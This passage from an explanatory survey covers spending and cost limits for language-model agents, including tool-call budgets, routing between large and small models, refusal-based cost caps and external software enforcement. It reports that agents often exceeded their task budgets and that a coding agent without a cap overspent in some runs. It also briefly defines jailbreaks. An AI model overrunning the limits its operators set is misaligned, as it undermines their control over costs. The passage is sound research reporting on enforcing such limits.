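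The limit is easy to enforce in text generation because a response does no harm until a user sees it. A program can calculate the total cost before sending the response and, if the cost is above 10, send a fixed refusal whose cost is known to be low. Every response sent would then be within budget, although about 9% of the Alpaca prompts would get a refusal instead of an answer. This wouldn't work for a vehicle's fuel, which can't be recovered once burned.

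Such a guarantee would still depend on the cost model, because a harmful response counts as safe if that model gives it a low cost. Ji and colleagues also leave open whether their theory extends to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards.

### Spending limits for language-model agents

*Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) studies language-model agents that pay for outside tools while carrying out tasks in many steps. To research a company, an agent might use a nearly free but unreliable web search, a moderately priced database of official filings, or an accurate data service that could use up most of the budget in one call. The paper sets a price for each tool and a hard budget for each task in StableToolBench, a collection of tasks that require such tools. Agents working on their own often exceeded the budget. Adding cost information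 to their instructions was not enough to keep them within it, and they still performed below what was achievable.

Several projects include the remaining budget in the model's instructions, as a written form of the augmented state. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) gives a model 500 questions and \$10,000 for tool calls. One version of the instructions includes the number of calls left. The other gives only the price, the total budget and the number of calls so far, so the model has to calculate how many are left. At \$50 per call, the budget allows 200 calls for the 500 questions. The paper varies the price to test whether models adapt.

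*Budget-Aware Agentic Routing via Boundary-Guided Training* (2026) limits how often an agent may use a large model instead of a smaller, cheaper one. At each step, the instructions list how many large-model calls have been used, how many are left and how many steps remain. After the last permitted call, the agent must use the small model. Expressed as an anytime constraint, a large-model call costs 1 and a small-model call costs 0. With a limit of 5 calls, the running cost has only six possible values and is easy to track, but predicting when the large model will make the most difference is hard.

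Instructing a model to stay within budget does not guarantee that it will, because it may fail to follow the instruction or miscalculate. Ordinary software outside the model can enforce the limit. Before each language model call, the software can calculate the highest possible cost from the price per token and a cap on output length, and allow the call only if the running cost plus this maximum is within budget. For example, if an agent has spent \$4.60 of \$5 and the next call can cost at most \$0.30, the software can allow it. If the software checks only after each call, the agent can exceed the budget by up to the cost of one call.

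Staying within budget is easier for an agent that pays for calls than for one driving a vehicle. The upper limits on the cost of calls are known, and the agent can usually stop at any time without paying more, so it can't get stuck where every option breaks the budget. But stopping early may leave the task unfinished and waste all the money spent. An external check can keep spending within budget, but how much the agent achieves still depends on which calls it pays for.

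Tests of spending limits also have to use limits low enough to have an effect. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) caps the cost of its agent system, SPELL, at \$5 per task on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The most expensive run cost \$2.66, and no run reached the cap on the paper's other three benchmarks. The cap therefore had no effect on SPELL, like the budget of 100 in McMahan and Zhu's longest trials. Codex CLI, a coding agent that ran without a cap, exceeded \$5 on Terminal-Bench in 4 of 240 runs, with a maximum of \$12.66.
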